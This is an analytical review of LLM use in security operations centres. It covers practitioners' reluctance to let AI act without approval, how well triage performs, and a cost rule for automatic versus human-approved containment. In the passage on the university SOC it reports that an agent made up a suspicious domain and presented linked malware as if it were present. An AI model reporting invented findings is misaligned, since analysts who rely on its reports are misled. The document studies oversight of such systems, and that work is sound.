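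The CISOs said that automation was essential because there were billions of alerts a day. One of them, at an international company with more than 150,000 employees, already had an LLM application that automated parts of incident response, such as triage of "impossible traveller" alerts. These appear when one account logs in from two distant places in less time than the journey would take. Volume is a persuasive reason to automate triage, because no team could examine every alert by hand, but it is a less persuasive reason to automate containment. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so people would have far fewer containment actions to approve than alerts to sort.

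Thurner and colleagues observe that managers emphasised the value of automation, while analysts emphasised the need for checking. However, they did not design the study to compare roles, and the analyst who feared delay is one exception. One manager interviewed by Roch and colleagues held both views. The manager called time a "massive success factor" in responding to attacks, but had little trust in systems that act autonomously because there was no assurance that they would not cause unnecessary damage.

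Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted LLMs to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people, because a missed attack can do far more damage than an unnecessary investigation. This makes sense when people review the LLM's alerts. If the LLM acts by itself, the same tendency would cause it to lock more innocent accounts and isolate more healthy machines, so an organisation that lets an LLM act may need to reconsider how far the LLM should err towards false alarms.

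### What the counts can hide

Falowo and Bou Abdo put numbers on the willingness to delegate. They accepted only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

| What respondents said about AI and automation | Yes |
|---|---|
| They trust AI to decide in high-stakes incidents without human intervention | 13% |
| They would support a move towards autonomous triage and containment without an analyst's oversight | 37% |
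| They believe that the benefits of AI-driven automation outweigh the risks of false alarms and missed attacks | 17% |
| They are integrating agentic AI into incident response | 84% |
| Automation has significantly shortened the time their organisation takes to detect or respond to incidents | 92% |

The question about autonomous triage and containment combines two decisions that practitioners treat differently. Someone who would let AI close routine alerts but never isolate a server cannot answer accurately, because a "yes" would count as support for autonomous containment and a "no" as opposition to autonomous triage. The question also gives no timeframe for "a move toward" autonomy, so a "yes" could mean next month or in ten years.

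"High-stakes" has no definition either, so one respondent may have thought of a hospital's systems and another of a senior manager's email account. Respondents could answer only yes or no, so they couldn't add conditions such as "yes, if we can reverse it", which were central to the reasoning of the experts Roch and colleagues interviewed.

The percentages still suggest that practitioners distinguish between situations. Since 37% supported autonomous triage and containment and only 13% trusted AI alone in high-stakes incidents, at least 24% of respondents must have held the first view without the second. They may want AI to handle ordinary incidents by itself and humans to take over when more is at risk. They may also have answered one question about the future and the other about the present.

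It is also consistent for 84% to be integrating agentic AI while only 13% trust it on its own, because "integrating" could mean running a pilot project or using an agent that asks permission before every change. The 92% figure covers automation in general, including playbooks without AI, so it does not establish that AI made anyone's response faster.

The Reddit counts also need careful interpretation. Nath and colleagues found 47 opinions about the autonomy of LLM tools, which they defined as the ability to work with little human supervision. Of these, 41 were negative. A negative opinion could be a complaint that a product sold as autonomous still needs constant supervision, or a belief that nobody should let it act alone. Both appear in the discussions. A better product might satisfy people with the first complaint, but those who hold the second view might refuse it however well it worked.

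Despite the negative opinions, practitioners liked much about the technology. Of the 271 opinions about what LLM tools can do, 174 were positive, as were 54 of the 64 about efficiency. But 55 of the 58 opinions about reliability were negative. Nath and colleagues conclude that practitioners are reluctant to grant the tools autonomy because they have experienced unreliable output. If this is right, practitioners will hand over more decisions as the tools improve, though some objections to delegation have little to do with reliability.

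### The decisions they reserve and why

Practitioners in the two interview studies and the Reddit discussions wanted to keep the following decisions for people. None of the reservations was unanimous.

| Decision kept for people | Main reason given | Where practitioners gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether suspicious activity is a real attack | AI lacks knowledge of the organisation and may miss a new kind of attack | Thurner and colleagues |
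| Whether to isolate systems in a major incident | The effects may be far-reaching or irreversible | Roch and colleagues |
| Whether a drastic action makes sense in the circumstances | A person has to bear responsibility for the result | Roch and colleagues |
| Whether to put a new or revised playbook into use | People have final responsibility for the response | Thurner and colleagues |
| How to assess risks and set security strategy | The answer depends on company context, experience and criteria that nobody has written down | Roch and colleagues |
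| How to direct forensic investigations and searches for hidden attackers | The work requires complex reasoning and judgement | Nath and colleagues |
| Whether the organisation's use of AI complies with its rules | The AI would in effect be overseeing itself | Nath and colleagues |
| How to communicate in a crisis with customers or lawyers | The task requires empathy and political skill | Roch and colleagues |
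| What to do about an employee's misconduct | Automatic monitoring and correction of people raises ethical and legal concerns | Roch and colleagues |

Practitioners keep some decisions for humans because LLMs can lack business context. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that an LLM kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft, and the model had no information about the backup schedule. About half of the participants blamed failures like this on a lack of context, and some blamed their own SOC for not supplying the right data.

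This kind of error is a reason to keep the decision for people only until the organisation gives the AI the schedule. This can be difficult because customers often own security products that do not work well together. Many of the experts Roch and colleagues interviewed also drew on experience in unrelated areas and gut feeling when information was incomplete and several options seemed equally good. No database contains this knowledge, and an organisation cannot easily supply it to a model, although gut feeling can also be wrong.

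Some security experts in the study by Thurner and colleagues expected LLMs always to fail against sophisticated attackers who use tools that nobody has seen before. The study did not test this prediction, and many of these experts said that they did not fully understand how LLMs work. People may also miss unfamiliar attacks, so the prediction alone does not show that they would do better.

The argument from accountability would still hold if the models improved greatly. A CISO in the same study asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible for an LLM's mistake. This CISO said that a customer who had lost data to ransomware would not care how advanced the technology was and would want someone to answer for the loss. Nath and colleagues found the argument in six posts. The writer of one wondered what would happen if an "AI employee" overlooked something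 and people came to harm, and expected that some human would have to take responsibility.

Accountability requires someone to answer for a decision, but not necessarily to approve it at the time. In the accounts case, the directors can answer for the agent's decision to disable an account because they set the rule that allowed it. They would find it harder to answer for a server shutdown that no one had considered in advance. The accountability argument is therefore strongest for actions the organisation has not anticipated and when a customer or regulator expects a person to explain why a choice was reasonable. For this reason, some of the experts Roch and colleagues interviewed wanted AI results that they could explain to management and legal authorities.

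Practitioners keep some responses for people partly because those responses can't be undone. The same experts were willing to let AI act too quickly if an attack would be damaging and the action could be reversed later. They were more reluctant when the result was permanent or could shut down a whole company.

Practitioners were least consistent about the law. Among the Europeans Thurner and colleagues interviewed, one analyst was convinced that no regulations applied, while an engineer regarded regulations as "showstoppers", especially for automation with LLMs. Participants in the United States were much less concerned about legal limits. Some of these participants must be wrong, unless they had different rules in mind, such as data protection and duties to customers. Their answers are good evidence of legal uncertainty, which can itself make a firm cautious, but they are not a reliable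 guide to what the law requires.

### Preferences and reported practice

None of these researchers watched a SOC at work during an incident. Their closest evidence of actual practice is practitioners' descriptions of systems already in use, and some of those descriptions match the stated preference for human control. A senior analyst on Reddit described an LLM that gathers the context of an alert and presents it for human review. The analyst said that it had cut average triage time from about 45 minutes to less than two, and that the team did not let it take actions.

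In other accounts, people make fewer of the decisions. One practitioner's team lets an LLM assess large numbers of low-impact alerts and passes only the unusual ones to a person. In another post, a practitioner reported that an employer had dismissed all eight of its entry-level analysts because automated playbooks did almost everything. The analysts had still been reviewing phishing by hand, and the company later gave that work to an AI tool.

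Out of 325 posts about uses of LLMs, Nath and colleagues counted five in which an LLM handled whole classes of routine tasks with full autonomy, and only some of these involved active measures against an attacker. In one, a self-described CISO had a system that judged the severity of an incident, isolated computers and disabled suspicious accounts by itself. The count is not an estimate of how many SOCs work this way, because people may be more inclined to write about a new system than an old one, and a company may not want its staff to discuss its defences in public. But the posts show that at least a few practitioners claim to have delegated decisions that many others reserve for humans.

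Practice may also be changing faster than opinions. Between November 2023 and September 2024, 27% of the Reddit posts about adoption came from people who were using LLM tools, and the share rose to 58% over the next eleven months. The earlier period contains only 26 such posts, so the size of the increase is uncertain. One reason for it, according to participants in the study by Thurner and colleagues, is that they expected attackers and competitors to use LLMs and saw little choice but to adopt them, even though they still doubted the tools' reliability.

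Interviews probably make human control look stronger than it is. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they check LLM output, and a few admitted they did not always check it. Most described human review as normal practice, but they talked about other safeguards much more than they used them. Nearly all participants mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported using it. Almost all agreed that hosting LLMs on their own premises would easily reduce the risk of leaks, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOCs.

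The study can also make some experience look more widespread than it was. The programme committee that accepted the paper pointed out that it labels a use or problem "experience-based" even if only one participant had encountered it and everyone else was speculating. The label therefore doesn't indicate how many SOCs have adopted a practice.

People can stop making a decision that policy still reserves for them. One SOC manager expected this to happen gradually, as analysts skip one review because the LLM has been right so far and then skip the next. The LLM would then be making more of the decisions without anyone having agreed to it.

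## Deciding whether an alert is an incident

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted an LLM to help with triage but not to make the decision. Whether a SOC can work that way depends on how many alerts it receives and what happens to an alert after someone closes it.

### From alert to verdict

Suppose the intruder in the accounts case tries the stolen password a day early. He logs in from abroad, looks around for a minute and leaves. The SIEM raises an alert and opens a ticket containing the account name, the time, the source address and the rule that fired. These details are rarely enough to judge whether a login is an attack.

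The AI system therefore gathers context. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did this in the SOC of a large university. Given an alert about traffic between the campus and a suspicious outside address, the agent looked up the outside address in threat-intelligence services. It searched the SIEM for the internal address involved, then found which device had been using that address at the time and who owned the device. Without the agent, analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of their time judging alerts.

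Next, the system proposes a verdict. The university's agent wrote a report with an assessment, the supporting evidence and a recommendation. Other systems produce a score, or just "close" or "escalate".

Finally, a person or the software acts on the verdict. An analyst investigates escalated alerts further and decides whether to declare an incident. Closed alerts leave the queue. The university's agent could not escalate or close alerts itself, because its tools could only read data and an analyst had to close every ticket. Some systems close alerts themselves. *CORTEX* (2025) and *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) both describe an earlier machine-learning system, Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT), which learns to imitate analysts' past decisions and dismisses alerts that look clearly harmless.

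In the accounts case, the AI searches the travel records and finds that the employee booked a trip to the country the login came from. She cancelled the trip by phone, but nobody updated the record. The AI wrongly closes the alert, though its decision is reasonable given the evidence it has.

### Closing an alert is a decision

An organisation takes no action on a closed alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that the alert may receive no further review, so an attack can continue undetected. A wrongly closed alert is also hard to spot because it looks like the thousands that were closed correctly. Escalating a harmless alert wastes an analyst's time, but the analyst can then correct the mistake.

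The team may get another chance to catch a missed attack, because many attacks trigger more than one alert. But the alerts can be hours or weeks apart and come from different security tools, and each may look unremarkable by itself. An AI that judges them one at a time could find a plausible reason to close every one. *A Graph-Based Approach* cites earlier work arguing that software can reveal such attacks by grouping related alerts. To catch missed attacks, the grouping software must still receive the alerts that triage has closed.

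### Ten thousand alerts a day

An invented SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. Its AI closes 95% of the harmless alerts and wrongly closes 5% of the real ones. For simplicity, each real alert is the only sign of a separate attack. On an average day, the alerts divide like this:

| | Harmless | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts received | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Closed by the AI | 9,490.5 | 0.5 | 9,491 |
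| Left for people | 499.5 | 9.5 | 509 |

The AI closes about 95% of alerts and misses one attack every two days. About one in 54 of the remaining alerts is real, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering. Its overall accuracy of 95% is almost useless as a measure here, because a system that closed every alert would be 99.9% accurate and miss every attack.

Using AI to screen alerts may be better than working without it, even if one attack is missed every two days. If the team can investigate 500 alerts a day without AI and picks them at random, it will find one real alert every two days and leave nineteen unexamined. A real team would do better than chance by starting with the most severe alerts. However, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how overloaded analysts skim by severity and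 suppress whole categories of alert, which creates blind spots that attackers can use.

Vendors make a similar argument. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which claims that 55% of alerts are never investigated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one. The article does not say how many people answered or how the company chose them, and Dropzone sells AI for investigating alerts, so it benefits if buyers believe the figures. Arithmetic supports the general point without the survey. At ten minutes each, 10,000 alerts a day would take about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour shifts. Requiring a person to review every closure would therefore cancel most of the benefit of AI triage in a SOC of this size.

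A common compromise is to check a random sample of the closed alerts. Suppose analysts re-examine 1% of them, or about 95 a day. The AI misses one attack every two days on average, and each miss has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the sample will include a missed attack about once every 200 days. In that time, the analysts will have checked about 19,000 alerts and the AI will have missed about 100 attacks. The analysts may also fail to recognise a missed attack when they see it. Six months of random checks without finding an error would therefore be weak evidence that the AI was safe.

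Real attacks may be rarer than in this example. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, the invented SOC would have one real alert a day, and its AI would miss one every 20 days. The random check would find a miss about once every five and a half years.

### Better ways to find missed attacks

A SOC can measure the miss rate much faster by planting test attacks. Testers imitate an intruder, for example by logging in to a test account from an unusual country and copying files, and keep a list of what they did. The resulting alerts go through normal triage. If the testers plant ten attacks a day for 30 days and the AI closes the alerts for 15 of the 300, the estimated miss rate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that people acting as attackers regularly test automated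 decisions, and note that published studies of working alert filters seldom report defences against attackers who make their activity look harmless.

The tests have to resemble real attacks. If every test account has "test" in its name, the AI may treat the alerts differently from real ones. The SOC also needs a way to tell responders that an escalated alert was a test before they shut down a server. Even well-designed tests cover only the attack methods the testers thought of.

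Targeted sampling makes better use of the analysts' 95 daily checks. They could concentrate on closed alerts that involve administrators' accounts, an alert type new to the SOC, or a search that returned no data. Suppose these groups make up a tenth of the closed alerts but contain half of the missed attacks. If the analysts spent all 95 checks on them, they would find a missed attack about every 40 days instead of every 200. The team should keep some random checks, because its ideas about where the AI fails could be wrong.

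For some of these groups, it may be better not to let the AI close alerts at all. Ndichu and colleagues describe systems that suppress an alert only when they are highly confident and escalate it when they are very uncertain. This approach would not have helped in the accounts case if the outdated travel record had made the AI confident.

The team can also find misses by working back from confirmed incidents. Once it knows that the intruder used the employee's account, it can search the closed alerts for earlier activity by that account and from the same address. It would then find the alert for the first login, see why the AI closed it and stop relying on travel records that nobody updates. This works only for attacks that someone eventually discovers.

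People also have to decide how many missed attacks are acceptable. Ndichu and colleagues report that working systems typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of real attacks. In the invented SOC, a 2% miss rate would mean one missed attack every five days. They suggest setting a limit first, then comparing how many alerts each system can remove without exceeding it. This makes the trade-off explicit, whereas a vendor's claim to remove 95% of alerts omits how many of them were real attacks.

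### How much of the evidence comes from live SOCs

The 5% miss rate in the example is an assumption, and LLMs have done both better and much worse in tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 100 alerts, half of them real. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 real alerts and 46 of the 50 harmless ones. In triage, it would have passed on 54 alerts, 50 of them real. At the same rates, it would pass on about 809 alerts a day in the invented SOC, only 10 of them real.

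Fifty real alerts are also too few to establish a low miss rate. A model that missed 5% of attacks would still have about a one in 13 chance of getting all 50 right. Results also depend on the model, since GPT-4o-mini scored 75% on the same test and 51% on another set of 35 alerts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect results for a triage agent on only six synthetic alerts, four of which represented attacks. The simple rules it was compared with found three of those four, so the agent detected only one more attack.

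*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. An LLM received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and details such as the user's role and usual hours. It reduced false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three. But depending on the run or configuration, it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which the events it was given included part of an attack. This left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert in the analysts' queue. If the invented SOC closed a third to a half of its real alerts, it would miss three to five attacks every day.

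These numbers are too small to give a general miss rate for LLMs, and the tests differed in their data and in what the models could see. In some tests the researchers select the evidence, so the model doesn't have to find it. *From Investigation Failures* introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test in which the system starts with one alert and has to search a working SIEM for evidence. This is closer to an analyst's job because the system can fail by not looking in the right place, although the attacks are still recordings.

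Ndichu and colleagues surveyed research on AI for filtering, ranking and grouping alerts and for assisting analysts, and examined how much of it comes from real operations. Their search ended in April 2026, and the survey includes 87 core studies. Only nine used real SOC alert data or evidence from use in the field. Another 65 relied on public test data or detailed simulations, and 13 on limited or synthetic data or simplified simulations. Members of the survey team wrote four of the nine, but co-authors without that conflict graded them.

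Only two of the nine studies concerned LLMs. One was Microsoft's trial of its own Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts, who worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. Ndichu and colleagues caution that the trial was unblinded and had not been peer reviewed or independently repeated, so these figures are best read as a vendor's claim. The other study examined analysts' questions to GPT-4 and did not measure accuracy. None of the nine therefore independently measures how often an LLM in a working SOC closes an alert about a real attack.

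The evidence for older machine-learning filters is somewhat better. One field study in the survey found that a filter caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts at a single organisation. But a filter can learn patterns that do not apply elsewhere, such as that a particular machine is always harmless. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment. Many filters also learn from analysts' past decisions, and Ndichu and colleagues warn that tired analysts may pass on their biases this way. They advise treating the published results as upper bounds on performance in real use.

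### What analysts ask an LLM

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' security. They were volunteers and could ask anything, within limits on confidential data.

About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, and in these analysts typically asked what a command did. In another 22%, analysts asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% were about code and search patterns. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Among the 950 queries about commands, about 3% were requests for a verdict, and these came from just seven analysts.

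Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts wanted evidence and context so that they could decide for themselves. This is reasonable, but the study's set-up also discouraged analysts from asking for verdicts. GPT-4 had no connection to the internet or the SOC's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. It could therefore explain a command but not check whether the user ran it regularly. Analysts with a better-connected tool might ask for more verdicts.

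Explanations can also influence the decision. GPT-4's answers about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next, even when the analyst asked only what a command did. The 4% figure measures only how often analysts explicitly requested a verdict, and the model's answers may have affected verdicts more often than that. Use was also very uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 of the queries.

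### Two SOCs where researchers built the tools

In two later studies, doctoral students worked inside a SOC and built LLM tools for the people who worked there. This let them observe work that interviews can miss, but it also meant they were evaluating their own tools. The two research teams share two senior members, so the studies are not fully independent.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports on six months at a multinational company, with 18 participants from the SOC and related security teams. Students on the project built three tools: one to write searches for the SIEM, one to analyse the cause of an incident, and one to look for equipment that had stopped reporting to the security software. They ran the models inside the company because analysts could not put alerts into public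 services such as ChatGPT.

The analysts were unhappy with the first version of the search tool. It relied mostly on examples from the SIEM vendor's website and could not read the alert under investigation, so it filled in generic or invented values. Analysts could have pasted the details into their request, but did not want to. The students added a separate box for logs, and the SOC director told analysts to contribute examples from their own work. Analysts then used the tool more often and found it less disruptive.

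Hahn and colleagues found that analysts treated the tools' output as provisional and considered whether they could inspect a result quickly, whether similar inputs gave consistent results, and whether checking took longer than the tool saved. One new recruit began investigations with the cause-analysis tool to get an idea of how to proceed. The company's AI governance team had not approved letting an LLM retrieve data from internal systems by itself, so analysts had to supply the equipment tool's data by hand. The study did not measure whether any of the tools led to better decisions about alerts.

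The university study gives more detail about verdicts. Banstola and colleagues spent about 14 months in the SOC and let experienced analysts use their agent for the last four months. The study covers 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026 on which six analysts chose to use the agent. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets.

Analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks. It reported its search results as text, and they would not rely on text that a model could have made up. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. The developers then had the software take a screenshot, which the model could not alter, of each page the agent consulted. Analysts used the agent on the other 105 tickets over the next nine weeks, and they kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the reports on those tickets. A screenshot is good evidence of what a service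 displayed, but it does not show whether the agent searched the right places or left something out.

The analysts accepted the agent's research more readily than its judgement. They used at least part of its text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. The published counts show where they disagreed:

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed as benign | Analyst filed as uncertain | Analyst filed as malicious |
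|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Local knowledge explains many of the changes. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts filed as benign, 15 concerned the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which can hide an attacker's traffic. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices, but the agent had no record of this. Among the seven tickets that the agent labelled malicious and the analyst labelled benign, Banstola and colleagues found one clear mistake by the agent and considered the other six open to argument. In the clear mistake, the alert included a link to an example of malware as background, and the agent reported that malware as if it were on the machine. In four of the other six, the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

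On another ticket, the agent named a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst asked where the domain had come from and discovered that the agent had made it up. Analysts sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. They base this on a weak comparison between recorded times and the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took by hand. One analyst's median time with the agent was 20.6 minutes, but that analyst had estimated eight minutes by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have avoided those they expected it to handle badly.

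A missed attack would most likely be among the 38 tickets that both the agent and the analyst considered benign. The analysts may have been right about all 38, but no independent analyst rechecked them. Banstola and colleagues suggest such a recheck as future work. It would need far more tickets, because at the rates in the worked example only about one closed alert in 19,000 is a missed attack.

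## Containing an attack under time pressure

Once an alert looks real, someone has to decide whether to cut off a computer or an account before the attacker gets further. The main argument for letting AI do this without asking is that attackers move faster than people can approve a response. The strength of that argument depends on how long approval takes and how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do.

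### How fast attackers move

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that investigates break-ins, measures "breakout time", the period between an attacker's initial access and movement onto another system. Criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025. The company calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker started copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

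Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents. In the fastest cases, attackers took 72 minutes to steal data, about a quarter of the previous year's figure, but a typical theft took longer. The sample leaves out attacks that a SOC stopped by itself, because Unit 42, the company's response team, joined each case only after the SOC had asked for help.

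Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which carries out the theft or the ransomware attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is a different measure from breakout time. The group that breaks in now often installs the other group's tools at the same moment, so a hand-off within 22 seconds doesn't mean that anyone has reached a second computer. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

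| Interval | 2025 | Earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to a second system, average for criminal groups | 29 minutes | About 48 minutes (2024) | CrowdStrike |
| Break-in to a second system, fastest case | 27 seconds | | CrowdStrike |
| Break-in to data theft, fastest cases | 72 minutes | About four times as long (2024) | Palo Alto Networks |
| Break-in to hand-off between groups, median | 22 seconds | More than 8 hours (2022) | Kutscher |
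| Break-in to discovery, median | 14 days | 11 days (2024) | Kutscher |

These times are all measured from when the attacker gets in, but defenders start responding later, when an alert fires. At CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes, an attacker who gets in at 2:00 and sets off an alert at 2:10 would reach a second system at 2:29. If the SOC needs 20 minutes to approve isolating the first computer, it would approve the isolation at 2:30, a minute after the attacker reached the second system.

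The 14 days in the last row complicate the argument for speed. An intruder who has been inside for two weeks has had plenty of time to reach other systems, and another 20 minutes may change little unless the intruder has just started copying or encrypting files. The attacker's current activity is therefore a much better guide to the urgency of an alert than an industry average.

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell AI products for defence, attribute the faster attacks to AI. Kutscher reports that attackers are using AI, but he doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of it. He blames most successful intrusions on human and organisational failures.

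### How long an approval takes

Published figures for approval times are hard to find, and containment figures often don't measure them. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 IBM report in which organisations took an average of 73 days to contain a breach after identifying it. That average is for containing the whole breach, which may involve hundreds of separate actions.

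Sasha Slankamenac, an architect who leads AI work at Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend "most of an hour" gathering information before making a judgement. This is the closest thing to an estimate. It is one person's impression, and it describes the investigation that comes before an approval, but an approver who receives a proposal without any evidence has to do at least some of that work before answering.

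The wait for approval also includes time when nobody is thinking about the attack. The on-call lead has to notice the message, find her laptop and log in. If that takes five minutes, reading the evidence takes ten and reaching the system's owner takes five, approval takes 20 minutes. If she sleeps through the message, it could easily take two hours.

In SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, Sean Malone, the CISO of BeyondTrust, argues that current attacks leave no time for handoffs and ticket queues. He is right that 20 minutes is too long to wait in a queue, but a team can remove the queue and keep the approver. An AI system that collects the evidence while the lead is logging in could halve the delay in this example and leave the decision with her. Palo Alto Networks found that the evidence of an attack was often already in the logs, but teams lost time in the early minutes piecing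 it together from separate tools.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

The choice between automatic isolation and human approval comes down to a comparison of two expected costs. Suppose an AI system proposes isolating a computer. Five quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that an attacker really has compromised the computer.
- *h* is the loss for each minute that the attacker stays connected.
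- *d* is the delay, in minutes, while the system waits for approval.
- *c* is the cost of isolating the computer wrongly.
- *r* is the share of wrongful isolations that a reviewer would stop.

If the AI acts immediately, delay causes no loss when the attack is real. Acting on a false alarm causes a loss of *c*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *c*, where *p* is the probability that the attack is real.

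If the AI waits for approval, a real attack costs *h* × *d* while it waits. When the alarm is false, the reviewer stops a share *r* of the wrongful isolations and approves the rest. The expected cost of waiting is *p* × *h* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *c*.

Subtracting the common part leaves a simple rule. Automatic action costs less when

*p* × *h* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *r* × *c*

The left side is the expected cost of waiting. The right side is the expected saving from having someone check.

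The following numbers are illustrative. The AI is right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9), an attacker causes $500 of damage a minute, approval takes 20 minutes, and a reviewer stops 80% of wrongful isolations (*r* = 0.8). A wrongful isolation costs $1,000 in lost work for an office laptop and $500,000 for a payment server, because customers can't pay.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful isolation | $1,000 | $500,000 |
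| Expected cost of waiting | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Expected saving from review | $80 | $40,000 |
| Cheaper arrangement | Automatic action | Human approval |
| Delay at which the two cost the same | About 11 seconds | About 89 minutes |
| Probability of compromise at which they cost the same, with a 20-minute delay | About 7% | About 98% |

For the laptop, waiting for a reviewer is worthwhile only if they answer within 11 seconds, while for the server, approval would still be cheaper if the reviewer took an hour. A single containment policy is therefore likely to be wrong for one of them. Even if the AI's accuracy rose to 95%, the payment server would still need approval, because waiting would cost $9,500 and review would save $20,000.

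The rule only compares isolating a laptop immediately with waiting for review. At the 7% chance of compromise in the last row, the better choice may be to leave the laptop alone and investigate further. The rule also doesn't justify isolating a laptop for every alert that remains after triage. If only one such alert in 54 is real, as in the invented SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, waiting costs about $185 and review saves about $785.

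### Assumptions behind the rule

The comparison assumes that reviewers never reject a correct action. If they instead reject 2% of correct isolations of the payment server, and each rejection lets the attacker cause $2 million of damage, the expected cost of asking for approval rises by about $36,000, which makes automatic action slightly cheaper. Even rare mistaken rejections can therefore outweigh what reviewers save by stopping false alarms. Both *r* and this rejection rate depend on how well people check AI output under pressure.

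The rule also assumes that isolation works equally well early or late and that damage grows by the same amount each minute. But damage can jump suddenly. If the attacker has moved to a second system by the time the approval arrives, isolating the first no longer stops the attack. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that encrypt the storage beneath an organisation's virtual machines, which disables all of them at once. A minute's delay costs almost nothing until the encryption starts, when it may cost millions, so an average of $500 a minute would badly understate the value of acting early.

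Acting early is sometimes worse than waiting. If responders cut off one of the six machines an intruder can access, he learns that somebody has noticed him and may hurry to use the other five. Cutting off a computer can also affect evidence that investigators want to preserve.

The example assumes the same loss of $500 a minute for both computers, which favors human approval because an attacker can probably do more harm on a payment server than on an ordinary laptop. If the loss on the server exceeded about $2,200 a minute, automatic isolation would be cheaper there too. A critical system is expensive to shut down but also expensive to leave under an attacker's control, so its importance alone is not enough reason to require human approval.

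The harm from a wrongful isolation also depends on when it happens. In the accounts case, payroll runs from the file server at six in the morning. Disconnecting the server from 2:15 to 3:15 would not affect the payroll run, but an hour's disconnection starting at 5:30 might delay everyone's wages. The promise to give a client round-the-clock access applies at both times. A policy that only records "file server: ask first" does not distinguish between those two hours.

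The length of the delay is also uncertain, and the longer the lead goes without answering, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be. Suppose she hasn't answered after 20 minutes and probably won't wake for another three hours. Waiting that long would cost an expected $81,000 on the payment server, twice what her review would save. It then makes sense for the system to act or, better, to call a second person.

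### A faster policy that contained fewer attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) includes a simulation that compares people and AI on speed and the number of attacks they contain. The simulation used 73 attack cases in an artificial company network. An LLM had already given a verdict on each alert, and a simulator applied different response policies to those verdicts.

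Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under another, the system immediately isolated the affected account or device if the LLM classified the alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closed alerts the LLM classified as benign and sent the remaining alerts to a person.

| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
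| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrongful automatic actions a day | None | About 2 out of 16 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast as having a person on every alert, but it contained about half as many attacks. It appears to have contained fewer mainly because the policy also closed alerts automatically, so when the LLM judged an attack benign, nobody responded to it. With a person on every alert, an attack could still be contained after the LLM misjudged it.

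The paper doesn't break down the difference of 15 attacks, but the LLMs' triage errors could account for it, since they removed 12 to 17 detected attacks from the analysts' queue. Neither policy could contain the 34 attacks, out of 73, that detection missed.

The median times are also less comparable than they look. The automatic policy's median of 8.9 minutes covers only the 17 attacks it contained, which may have been the more obvious ones. A SOC that compared the two policies only by median response time would pick the one that let more attacks continue.

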